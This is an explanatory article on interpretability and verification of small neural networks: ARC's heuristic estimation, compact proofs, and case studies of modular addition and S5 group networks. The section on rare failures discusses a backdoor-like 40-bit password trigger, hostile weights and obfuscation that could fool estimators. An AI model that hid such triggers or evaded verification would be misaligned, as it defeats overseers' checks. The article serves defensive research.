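An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs now has a surprise of only log₂(4/3) bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits to state and makes the two halves of the circuit slightly more likely to disagree. This raises the probability of TRUE to about 78%, which barely offsets the extra bits. The last 7 bits complete the explanation by stating that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so their OR is always TRUE.

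The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, but the 107-bit ones are not. Surprise accounting can still compare them, and it adds the counterparts of proof length and tightness in a single unit. It also suggests when to stop looking, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total is about as large as the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. ARC expects that treating a cryptographic hash function's outputs as random is the best anyone could do, since they are designed to look random.

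### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC turned to a goal that is easier to test. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network, some method of reasoning from the weights estimates the average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling N inputs gives an average squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N, which is the error the method has to match.

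The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such methods "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this rule with the task of estimating an average score over the numbers up to 2^30, where each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

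Suppose the scores of 1,000 of the numbers add up to −30. Sampling would put the average over all 2^30 numbers at −0.03. A mechanistic estimate is based on the presumption that the scores are unrelated and average zero, so it changes only the part of the total that has been checked, which gives −30/2^30, or about −0.00000003. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, implies that the true average is nearly as close to zero as coin flips would make it, as expected under that presumption.

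For networks with more structure, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lets its estimators receive advice, a string that explains the weights. The advice could just contain the answer, which is the same loophole that the string "the accuracy is 99.9%" created for compact proofs. Compact proofs close the loophole by requiring a valid bound for every string. ARC instead requires the estimator to do well on average over many related questions and limits the advice to roughly the length of the weights.

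The estimator does not have to check whether the advice is true. ARC defends this by imagining that the advice comes from an algorithm that watches the network being trained. If training tried many sets of weights and kept an unusually unlucky one, the algorithm could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it. Requiring a check would multiply the estimator's allowed running time by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

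### Results for random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with MLPs whose weights are random, as they are before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such a network without running any input through it. For a single ReLU whose input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the basic step is to find the average output with calculus, which gives 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

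For a whole network, the method summarizes the possible values at each layer by their cumulants and carries these to the next layer. The cumulants are the means, the covariances and, if needed, higher terms that measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. Including higher cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate. For a network of width n and fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks as 1/n^K.

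For small enough errors, the team proved that their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times better than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better for networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

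The results for rare events matter most here. An added final step outputs 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always produce no such events and give an estimate of zero.

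The estimates can also guide training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) argues that ordinary training may never encounter a dangerous event if it is rare enough, but training against an estimate could still make the event less likely. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tried this by training a small network to imitate another random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

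Depth remains a problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up a public contest to improve on its methods, and its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the first phase, which used networks 32 layers deep and 256 wide, tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then switched to networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 wide to make methods based on cumulants more competitive.

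*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the first phase, reports that one mechanistic entry's error after 32 layers was 77% lower than that of one of ARC's own methods on the same networks. The entry's error was still 7.94 times that of a sampling method that chose its inputs using the systematic near-perpendicular vectors described above.

ARC had also hoped to prove that mechanistic methods can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so its sum over all N is infinite. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic method makes the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported that this is possible for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments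 satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original conjecture, that mechanistic methods can at least match sampling, is still open.

### Tiny trained networks

Trained networks are much harder because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the lowest orders would miss them. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) collects trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases. Most of ARC's work has gone into recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and must give the position of the second-largest number. The inputs are real numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so nobody can test a network on every input.

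The simplest network that ARC describes has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC divided the plane of inputs into regions where the network is linear and used a few of the weights to calculate an error rate almost equal to the true one. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four of the regions and 22 for two near-equalities that make the network accurate. This total plausibly matches how much selection the training applied, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

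A network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. For this network, the Alignment Research Center roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of regions to check.

The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what some of its 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others compute maxima that leave out a different number, which helps to find the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons have dense connections, and ARC had not turned its partial understanding of the network into an estimate that is competitive with sampling. ARC has posed finding such an estimate as an open challenge.

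The largest-number network has 19 times as many parameters as the recurrent network, yet the cubic proof guarantees about 95% accuracy for it. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a proof will be. The largest-number network applies one softmax, while the recurrent network applies 16 ReLUs at each of ten steps, and each step depends on the one before.

### Rare failures and hidden ones

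The options differ most when failures are rare or someone has chosen the weights to deceive:

| Option | What it gives | Can it rule out a rare failure? | Can hostile weights fool it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the original network | A certain bound | Yes, if all the relevant cases pass | No, the bound just gets worse |
| Proof about a fine-tuned network | A certain bound for the new network | Yes, for the new network | No |
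| Proof with randomly checked entries | A bound with a stated confidence | No, the draw can miss it | No more often than the stated error rate |
| Heuristic estimate | A best guess | No, but it can estimate how likely the failure is | Yes, if they hide the relevant structure |

Suppose a network misbehaves only if its input contains a particular 40-bit password. A random input has about one chance in a trillion of triggering this, so ordinary testing will miss it. If the password check is visible in the weights, a heuristic estimator could get the right probability by multiplying forty factors of ½. But if someone has disguised the check, the estimator may miss it and return a probability that is far too low. A sound verifier wouldn't find the password either, but it would fail to certify those inputs, so its result would be unhelpful but not false.

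The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network were obfuscated this way, analyzing its finished weights would be hopeless. ARC proposes watching training and recording structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. This only helps people with access to the whole training process, and ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

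ARC defends heuristic estimates by arguing that if a network's behaviour is far from what independence predicts, some structure must be responsible, and including that structure in the advice should correct the estimate. This is a conjecture, and it is little help to someone who needs to know today whether an estimate has missed something. A proof can also be unhelpful, because a bound of 0% is valid but uninformative. Gross told Filan that nothing so far looks like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up, but this view relies partly on changing networks to make them easier to prove things about.

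In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

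## Bounding a nonlinear layer: modular addition as numerical integration

The largest-number network has no ReLUs, so a proof about it can always fall back on multiplying out the matrices. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network where this is impossible because a layer of 512 ReLUs performs most of the computation.

They illustrate the difficulty with a chain of k matrices, each m × m. If nothing comes between the matrices, they can be multiplied into one matrix of m² numbers, however long the chain is. If there is a ReLU after each matrix, all km² numbers still matter. For ten 100 × 100 matrices, that means 100,000 numbers instead of 10,000.

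### A network that adds on a circle

The task is addition modulo 59, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 58 and taking the remainder after dividing by 59. For example, 50 + 23 = 73, so the answer is 14. The network is a one-layer transformer whose attention to each of the two numbers is fixed at ½, so the attention layer only averages them. The team trained 151 such networks from different random starting points on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Training continued until the networks got every pair right.

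With the attention fixed, the network is linear before the ReLUs and linear after them. Apart from a small contribution that bypasses the MLP, the logit of an answer c is

logit(a, b, c) ≈ Σᵢ Lᵢ(c) · ReLU( ½Vᵢ(a) + ½Vᵢ(b) )

where Vᵢ(a) is what the number a feeds into neuron i, and Lᵢ(c) is how strongly neuron i affects the logit of c.

Earlier research had already worked out what such a network computes. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes an algorithm with four steps:

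1. Place the numbers a and b on a circle at the angles ka and kb. Here k is 2πf/59 for some whole number f, called the frequency, so counting from 0 to 58 goes around the circle f times and adding 59 changes nothing.
2. Average the two points. The result is at a distance of |cos(k(a−b)/2)| from the centre, either at the angle k(a+b)/2 or directly opposite.
3. Double the angle to get k(a+b). This also removes the ambiguity, since half a turn doubled is a full turn.
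4. Compare the result with the angle kc of each possible answer c.

The logit that comes out is

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c))

which is highest when c is the right answer. The averages lie inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza, hence the name. The alternative "clock" algorithm stays on the edge of the circle and has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily supply.

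A single frequency isn't enough to identify the answer reliably. At frequency 12, an answer that is off by 5 scores 0.994 times as much as the right one. At frequency 18, the same answer scores −0.987 times as much, so using both frequencies rules it out. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and most of the other networks use three to five.

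*The Clock and the Pizza* established that the ReLUs double the angle in step 3 by running every input through the layer, but nobody had explained how they do it. Running every input takes about 228 million multiplications for each of the layer's two matrices (3,481 inputs × 512 neurons × 128 dimensions). Yip and colleagues observe that it compresses nothing as an explanation. They wanted a check in which the number of operations grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, instead of with their product.

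### Two regularities in the weights

The first regularity is that each neuron has one main frequency. For most neurons in the closely studied network, a single frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in the neuron's input and over 98% of the variation in its output weights. A neuron with main frequency k therefore has roughly

Vᵢ(a) = cos(ka + φᵢ) and Lᵢ(c) = wᵢ cos(kc + ψᵢ)

The phases φᵢ and ψᵢ say how far each wave is shifted, and wᵢ combines the sizes of the two waves.

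Second, the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, so ψᵢ ≈ 2φᵢ. The input phases are also spread all the way around the circle. For frequency 12, the average gap between neighbouring phases is 0.054 radians, so about 116 neurons share that frequency.

### From a sum to an integral

By a standard identity, the average of cos(ka + φ) and cos(kb + φ) is

cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)

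The first factor is the same for every neuron with that frequency, so its size can move outside the ReLU. Writing s for k(a+b)/2, the contribution of these neurons to the logit of c is

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU(±cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

where the sign is that of the first factor.

Each term in the sum is the area of a rectangle. Its width is wᵢ, and its height is the value of a certain curve at the point φᵢ. If there are many neurons and their rectangles cover the whole circle, the total is close to the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues call this the infinite-width lens, because the sum would turn into an integral if the layer had infinitely many neurons. Up to a constant scale, the integral gives exactly the cosine that the pizza algorithm needs:

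∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

To see why, replace s + φ with a new variable θ. This moves the starting point of the integral, but the curve repeats after a full turn, so the area stays the same. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − x), where x is k(a+b−c), and expanding it splits the integral in two:

cos(x) · ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ) dθ + sin(x) · ∫ ReLU(cos θ) sin(2θ) dθ

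The first integral is ⅔. The second is zero because its positive and negative parts cancel. If the sign inside the ReLU is negative, shifting θ by half a turn makes it positive and leaves cos(2θ) unchanged, so the result is the same.

The proof uses the symmetry when it shifts the starting point. Changing the inputs or the answer rotates the circle, so different neurons fill each role, but the total depends only on x. Gross told Filan that this is the real content of the proof. After the shift, everything that depends on a, b and c is outside the integral. It only remains to show that what is left inside is positive, and the choice of nonlinear function hardly matters.

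A later experiment supports this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a similar network with ReLUs to add modulo 23, then replaced the ReLUs with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but dropped to around 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. This is as expected, because the remaining integral is zero when cos θ or cos³ θ replaces ReLU(cos θ), but stays positive with the other functions.

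### Bounding the error

A real network has finitely many neurons, so the proof has to limit how far the sum of rectangles can be from the integral. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two halves:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

For the main frequency, the linear half integrates to zero. Because it is linear, one can also compute its effect separately for a and b and add the results, without considering every pair. The bound is therefore about the other half, where the curve is

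h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ)

C sorts the neurons by phase and lays their rectangles side by side, scaled so that the widths add up to 2π. Suppose neuron i's rectangle runs from u to v. The rectangle has the constant height h(φᵢ), so it is wrong at a point z by |h(z) − h(φᵢ)|. The slope of h is never steeper than √(sin²(s+φ) + 4cos²(s+φ)), which is at most 2. The difference in height is therefore at most 2|z − φᵢ|, and adding this up over the rectangle gives

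error from neuron i ≤ (φᵢ − u)² + (v − φᵢ)²

This formula applies if φᵢ lies between u and v. A neuron's phase can also lie outside its rectangle, because the rectangle widths come from the weights rather than from the gaps between phases. In that case, the bound is |(v − φᵢ)² − (u − φᵢ)²|.

The output phases aren't exactly twice the input phases, which adds a second error. A cosine never changes faster than its argument, so this error is at most the sum of each rectangle's width times |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|.

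Neither limit depends on a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a possible answer.

C can tighten the bound in two ways. First, h repeats every half turn, so C can fold the circle in half, which makes the rectangles narrower. For frequency 12, this reduces the total bound from 0.73 to 0.59. Second, the row of rectangles can start anywhere on the circle, so C uses the starting point that gives the lowest bound. Every starting point gives a valid bound, as does every choice of the gap g in the largest-number proofs.

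The computation for the integration step grows with the number of neurons plus p, which is 512 + 59 = 571. Checking every input would instead mean running 3,481 inputs through all 512 neurons. The p term comes from calculating the average size of the integral, which is used for comparison below. C also has to extract the phases and widths from the weights, and confirming that each neuron's weights follow a cosine means reading tables with 59 × 512 entries. Yip and colleagues expect that a better description of the network would avoid this, but they leave it to future work.

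### What the bound gives

The integral has an average size of about 0.85, and dividing an error by this gives the relative error. Someone who assumed that this part of the layer outputs nothing would have a relative error of 1, so a bound below 1 means that the explanation accounts for something. These are the results for the closely studied network:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
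| True relative error, from running every case | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit on the relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The integral is therefore an excellent description of what these neurons compute, but the proof can confirm only about half of it or less.

Splitting the ReLU into two halves makes a big difference. For the whole ReLU, the total bounds are between 0.34 and 0.55 before dividing by the size of the integral. That size is only 0.42 because the linear half contributes nothing. The bound for frequency 12 is then worse than assuming the output is zero, and the other three are only slightly better than that.

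To find out whether other networks work the same way, the team checked which of the 151 had the same main frequency on the input and output sides of every neuron. In 100 networks, all 512 neurons matched, and in another 27, fewer than ten failed to match. The 100 fully matching networks have 358 frequencies between them. For 295 of these (82%), the true errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the naive assumption of zero. Both figures are absolute, so the median relative error bound is about 0.47. It isn't clear whether the 0.40 includes the phase error.

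That median describes the cases where the explanation fits well, since it leaves out a third of the networks and 18% of the frequencies in the rest. The regularities are also weaker in some of the 100 networks. In 22 of them, the doubling of the phases is less exact for at least one frequency, with an R² of 0.9 or lower. (R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for.)

### Why the bound is ten times too high

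The proof assumes that the curve moves away from each rectangle as steeply as possible, always in the harmful direction, and adds up the errors as if none cancelled. In the real network, a rectangle that covers too much area often has a neighbour that covers too little, so some of the errors cancel.

Uneven spacing makes the bound worse. For N evenly spaced neurons of equal weight, the formula above gives 2π²/N, or π²/N after folding the circle, which is 0.085 for 116 neurons. The actual bound for frequency 12 is about 0.46 before adding the phase error. The gaps between phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is roughly what random phases would give.

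But the true error is smaller than chance would explain. By a rough calculation, if the 116 phases were random and every neuron had equal weight, the relative error would typically be about a third, while the trained network's is 0.05. Perhaps neurons in sparse stretches of the circle have larger weights to compensate. The infinite-width view requires this, since each weight should be roughly proportional to the distance between the neuron's neighbours.

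Yip and colleagues tried to use the cancellation. They wanted to centre each rectangle on its neuron's phase, measure where the rectangles overlap or leave gaps, and let overlaps offset adjacent gaps. They found no efficient way to compute the effect, and the bounds they could get with this approach were too crude.

A result by He and colleagues suggests another way to approach it. If the activation function is x² instead of ReLU, each neuron's contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

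cos²(k(a−b)/2) · [ cos(k(a+b−c)) + 2cos(kc + 2φᵢ) + cos(k(a+b+c) + 4φᵢ) ]

The first term in the brackets is the signal and the other two are noise. With equal weights, the noise cancels for every input if the points on the circle at angles 2φᵢ average to its centre and the points at angles 4φᵢ do too. Checking both conditions takes one pass through the neurons. For ReLUs there are infinitely many such conditions, but the later ones matter less and less. C could therefore check the first few and use worst-case bounds for the rest. Nobody seems to have tried this on a trained ReLU network.

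### What the second frequency does

The pizza algorithm is weak when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. For 50 and 23, the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)| is only 0.03 at frequency 12, so the neurons at that frequency contribute almost nothing. The other three frequencies have factors of 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98, so the network can still find the answer, but with a smaller margin.

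The closely studied network turned out to depend on this factor much less than the algorithm predicts. Yip and colleagues compared its logits with two formulas:

| | R² for pizza logits, with the factor | R² for clock logits, without it |
|---|---|---|
| All the logits | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Only the part from the absolute-value half of the ReLUs | 0.99 | 0.85 |

So the absolute-value half follows the pizza algorithm, and a second, smaller wave in each neuron's input compensates for the weak spot. The second wave's frequency is almost always twice the main one. For example, neurons with frequency 12 also respond to 24, and those with frequency 22 also respond to 44, which is equivalent to 15 because 59 − 44 = 15. The second wave's phase is about twice the main phase plus half a turn.

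The same kind of integral gives the effect of this wave. If it is β times as large as the main wave, it adds

−(π/2) · β · cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(k(a−b)) is about −1, so the expression becomes positive and supports the right answer where the main wave fails. When a and b are equal, it slightly reduces an already strong signal.

Yip and colleagues derive this by treating the two waves separately, which isn't strictly valid for a ReLU. But the whole contribution comes from the ReLU's linear half, where adding the waves is exact, so the derivation omits only the second wave's effect on the absolute-value half.

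A second wave about 18% as large as the first would even out the signal best, keeping the overall factor between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of letting it range from 0 to 1. A wave of that size accounts for about 3% of the variation in a neuron's input, which fits the finding that the main frequency accounts for over 96%. By the usual standards of interpretability, a researcher might well have dismissed the remaining few percent as noise.

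The pattern holds in the other networks too. In about 84% of their neurons, the second-largest frequency is double the main one.

### What the theorem does and doesn't cover

For each main frequency, the proof bounds the distance between the integral and the weighted sum over that frequency's neurons, for the absolute-value half of the ReLUs. It doesn't bound the network's accuracy. *Interactions between crosscoder features* says that the work on modular addition and groups obtained non-vacuous proofs for models that solve more interesting tasks. For modular addition, the non-vacuous bound applies only to the error within the layer.

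To get from there to accuracy, a proof would have to limit everything the calculation leaves out. Yip and colleagues list the main omissions:

- the linear half's contribution at the main frequency, which is zero for the integral but not for a finite sum
- the parts of each neuron's input that don't fit the main wave, including the second wave
- the MLP's bias terms, which are constants added to each neuron's input
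- the paths that bypass the MLP

They suggest writing every matrix as an idealized version plus a remainder and bounding the effect of all the remainders, but haven't done so. Such a proof would again run into the problem of small unexplained errors, this time with a nonlinear function between the matrices.

Brute force quickly shows that this network's accuracy is 100%, but the partial bound is useful because the compute it requires doesn't grow with the number of input pairs. Gross told Filan that the compute needed to check an explanation should ideally be about the number of parameters plus the number of data points, and that the integration argument roughly achieves this for its part of the network. Most of the remaining work is then confirming that the weights match the explanation.

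The approach could transfer to another layer only if some quantity, like the phase, orders the neurons along a line or circle, the weights are roughly proportional to the spacing of the neurons, and neighbouring neurons respond almost equally to every input. Yip and colleagues warn that finding such a description takes a lot of labour and mathematical exploration, and say that practical use would require automated tools.

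### Later work on modular addition

He et al. later found the same regularities, doubled phases spread nearly evenly around the circle, in networks without an attention layer. They partly explained these regularities by proving that, for the activation function x² and small initial weights, training moves a neuron's output phase towards twice its input phase. The starting phases are random, so with enough neurons the final phases cover the circle.

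They also built networks with 128 neurons by hand to see how much the spread of the phases matters. The loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the phases were spread around the whole circle and 4.82 when they were confined to a fifth of it. Guessing uniformly among the 23 answers would give a lower loss, about 3.1. When the phases are confined, the rectangles cover only part of the curve, so their sum is no longer close to the integral.

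Doubling is a special case of a more general rule. If a network has separate weights for a and b, each neuron has two input phases, and its output phase is their sum. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) observes this pattern in a network with 1,024 neurons, again with evenly spread phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built this way, with random phases, gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This confirms the infinite-width view, but it does not show how far a particular trained network is from the limit. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports that neurons also group by frequency, with their phases spread out, in networks with the activation function x².

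The distinction between clocks and pizzas now looks less sharp. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates and the frequencies together single out one. They show that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, which fits the three to five frequencies in most of Yip and colleagues' networks. The idea of a shared algorithm also fits Yip and colleagues' finding that a network can have pizza-like neurons but produce clock-like logits.

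Other results limit what a proof can assume. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own doesn't have to converge to a single frequency. The smaller waves also vary between architectures. When He and colleagues started each neuron with a single frequency and trained the network with ReLUs, the input weights developed small components at three and five times that frequency, but not at twice. The correction that Yip and colleagues found may therefore be specific to networks like theirs, and a verifier would have to measure the smaller waves in each network instead of assuming them.

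## Testing rival explanations: networks that multiply group elements

Addition modulo 59 is an example of a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity, e) must leave the others unchanged, and each element x must have an inverse, x⁻¹, that undoes it. The next case study used the group S5, which consists of the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The product xy means rearranging the objects by y and then by x, and the order usually matters.

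Two research teams had already explained how small networks learn to multiply in S5, and their explanations conflicted. This gave Wu and colleagues a chance to see whether compact proofs can help decide between rival explanations. They trained 100 networks, each with one layer of 128 ReLUs, on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. The logit of an answer z is

logit(z) = β(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU( lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) )

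where lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y) are what the two inputs feed into neuron i, uᵢ(z) is how strongly the neuron affects the logit of z, and β(z) is a bias term.

### Two explanations of the same networks

The older explanation uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(x) to every element x so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). One representation of S5 consists of the 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange the coordinates of a vector. None of these matrices changes a vector whose five coordinates are equal, and removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split into smaller representations. S5 has seven irreducible representations, including the sign representation, which gives 1 for a permutation made from an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

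Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that a network turns x and y into matrices, uses its ReLUs to multiply them, and compares the product with each possible answer z by computing the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. In the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus 1, so it is highest when xyz⁻¹ leaves everything in place. This happens only if z = xy. In the S5 network they studied most closely, the traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only this part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%.

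The rival explanation uses cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations in S5 that leave object 5 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same group element gives a coset. This subgroup has five cosets of 24 permutations each, one for each place object 5 can end up.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, the permutations of six objects. They found that most neurons respond almost identically to all the permutations in a coset. One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether xy sends object 5 to place 1. Give the five places the scores 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If y sends object 5 to place j, and x sends whatever is in place k to place 1, the neuron's input is

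(score of k) − (score of j)

The product sends object 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k, and the input is then 0. If the input is positive, the neuron fires and raises the logits of answers that don't send 5 to 1. If the input is negative, the product doesn't send 5 to 1 either, but the ReLU returns 0, so the network needs more neurons to cover these cases. There are 25 tests of this kind, one for each pair of object and place, and together they identify any permutation.

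Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the ReLUs multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the logits resemble traces only because the network in effect counts the cosets that xy and z share. Two teams had studied the same architecture on the same task and reached different conclusions, each supported by experiments.

### Vectors that the group shuffles

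Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons fit together. Their explanation starts from a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. The four corners of a tetrahedron are an example for the permutations of four objects, since some rotation or reflection produces each rearrangement of the corners. For S5 and the standard representation, the ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

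Apart from scale, a neuron's weights are then

l(x) = bᵀρ(x)a, r(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′, u(z) = −bᵀρ(z)b′

where b and b′ are vectors from the ρ-set and a is some other fixed vector. There is a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of b and b′ (or several that add up to one), and a is the same for all of them. The coset example fits this pattern. Its five scores measure how far each of the five vectors extends in the direction of a.

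Adding up the neurons gives the logit

−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU( bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′ )

with the sum running over all pairs. Now replace b with c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and b′ with c′ = ρ(y)b′. These matrices only shuffle the ρ-set, so c and c′ still run through all the pairs, and the sum becomes

−Σ cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′ · ReLU( aᵀ(c − c′) )

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Shifting the starting point of the integral had the same effect in modular addition. Gross told Filan that the symmetry found there inspired the work on groups.

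The five-vector example shows why the right answer gets the highest logit. If the vectors have length 1, the product of a vector with itself is 1 and the product of two different ones is −¼. Each pair therefore adds a quarter of its ReLU value to the logit, unless x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves c′ onto c, in which case the pair subtracts the full value. For the right answer, nothing moves, so the only pairs that subtract are those with c = c′, whose ReLU value is 0. A wrong answer always moves some vector to a place with a higher score, which makes its logit lower than the right answer's. With the scores above, the smallest difference is 2.5, which occurs when the wrong answer swaps two places with neighbouring scores. The right answer therefore leads by 2.5 on all 14,400 inputs.

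The earlier explanations left these details open. The coset explanation requires a neuron's input to be zero for products in one particular coset, but many choices of scores meet that requirement, including some that also leave the input close to zero for other products. Its only claim about the output weights is that they are smaller on that coset. It also omits the bias, which the network uses together with the sign representation. The representation explanation treats the ReLU layer as a black box.

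The new account also explains why the networks Chughtai and colleagues studied learned the standard representation much more often than another representation that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Across all seven representations, the smaller the smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learn the representation.

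For a single list of weights, the new description is equivalent to the two old ones combined. Wu and colleagues prove that if a list is both constant on cosets and built from one irreducible representation, it must come from a ρ-set in this way. The new description adds an account of how a neuron's three lists depend on each other and how the neurons complement one another.

### From the explanation to a bound

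As described earlier, the verifier builds an idealized model from labels on the neurons and counts the inputs for which that model's winning margin is larger than its maximum possible distance from the real network. Here, the labels give each neuron's representation, ρ-set and vectors. The verifier first checks that the group permutes the vectors in each ρ-set, and that a and the scale are the same throughout each circuit. It can then find the margin by running the idealized model on a single input, because the change of variables guarantees the same margin on every other input.

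Limiting the distance takes nearly all the work. Let h be the list of the real network's 128 neuron outputs for some pair, and h̃ the idealized model's list. Then no logit can differ between the two models by more than

D · ‖h‖ + E · ‖h − h̃‖ + B

where ‖h‖ is the length of h as a vector. D is the largest difference, over all answers, between the real and idealized output weights, E is the largest size of the idealized output weights, and B is the largest difference in the bias. D, E and B don't depend on the inputs, so the verifier computes them only once. It uses this limit for the wrong answers. For the right answer, it computes the error exactly, which takes only one logit per pair.

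Brute force calculates all 120 logits for each pair. With m neurons and |G| elements in the group, its running time grows as m|G|³, while the verifier's grows as m|G|². The verifier saves this time in the last layer. It still computes every neuron's output for every pair, so the explanation compresses the ReLU layer less than the integration argument did for modular addition. Wu and colleagues also derive a looser limit that treats x and y separately. Its running time would grow only as m|G|, but they report no bounds from it.

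Gross told Filan that this "fiddly" work of comparing two sets of matrices was the same for the largest-number, modular addition and group networks. Each task needs its own new part of the proof, but the part that bounds the errors might also work for other networks.

### The results for 100 networks

| Proof | Mean bound | Growth in running time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | m\|G\|³ | 2.20 s |
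| Coset explanation | 0% | m\|G\|² | – |
| New explanation, all networks | 50.4% | m\|G\|² | 0.75 s |
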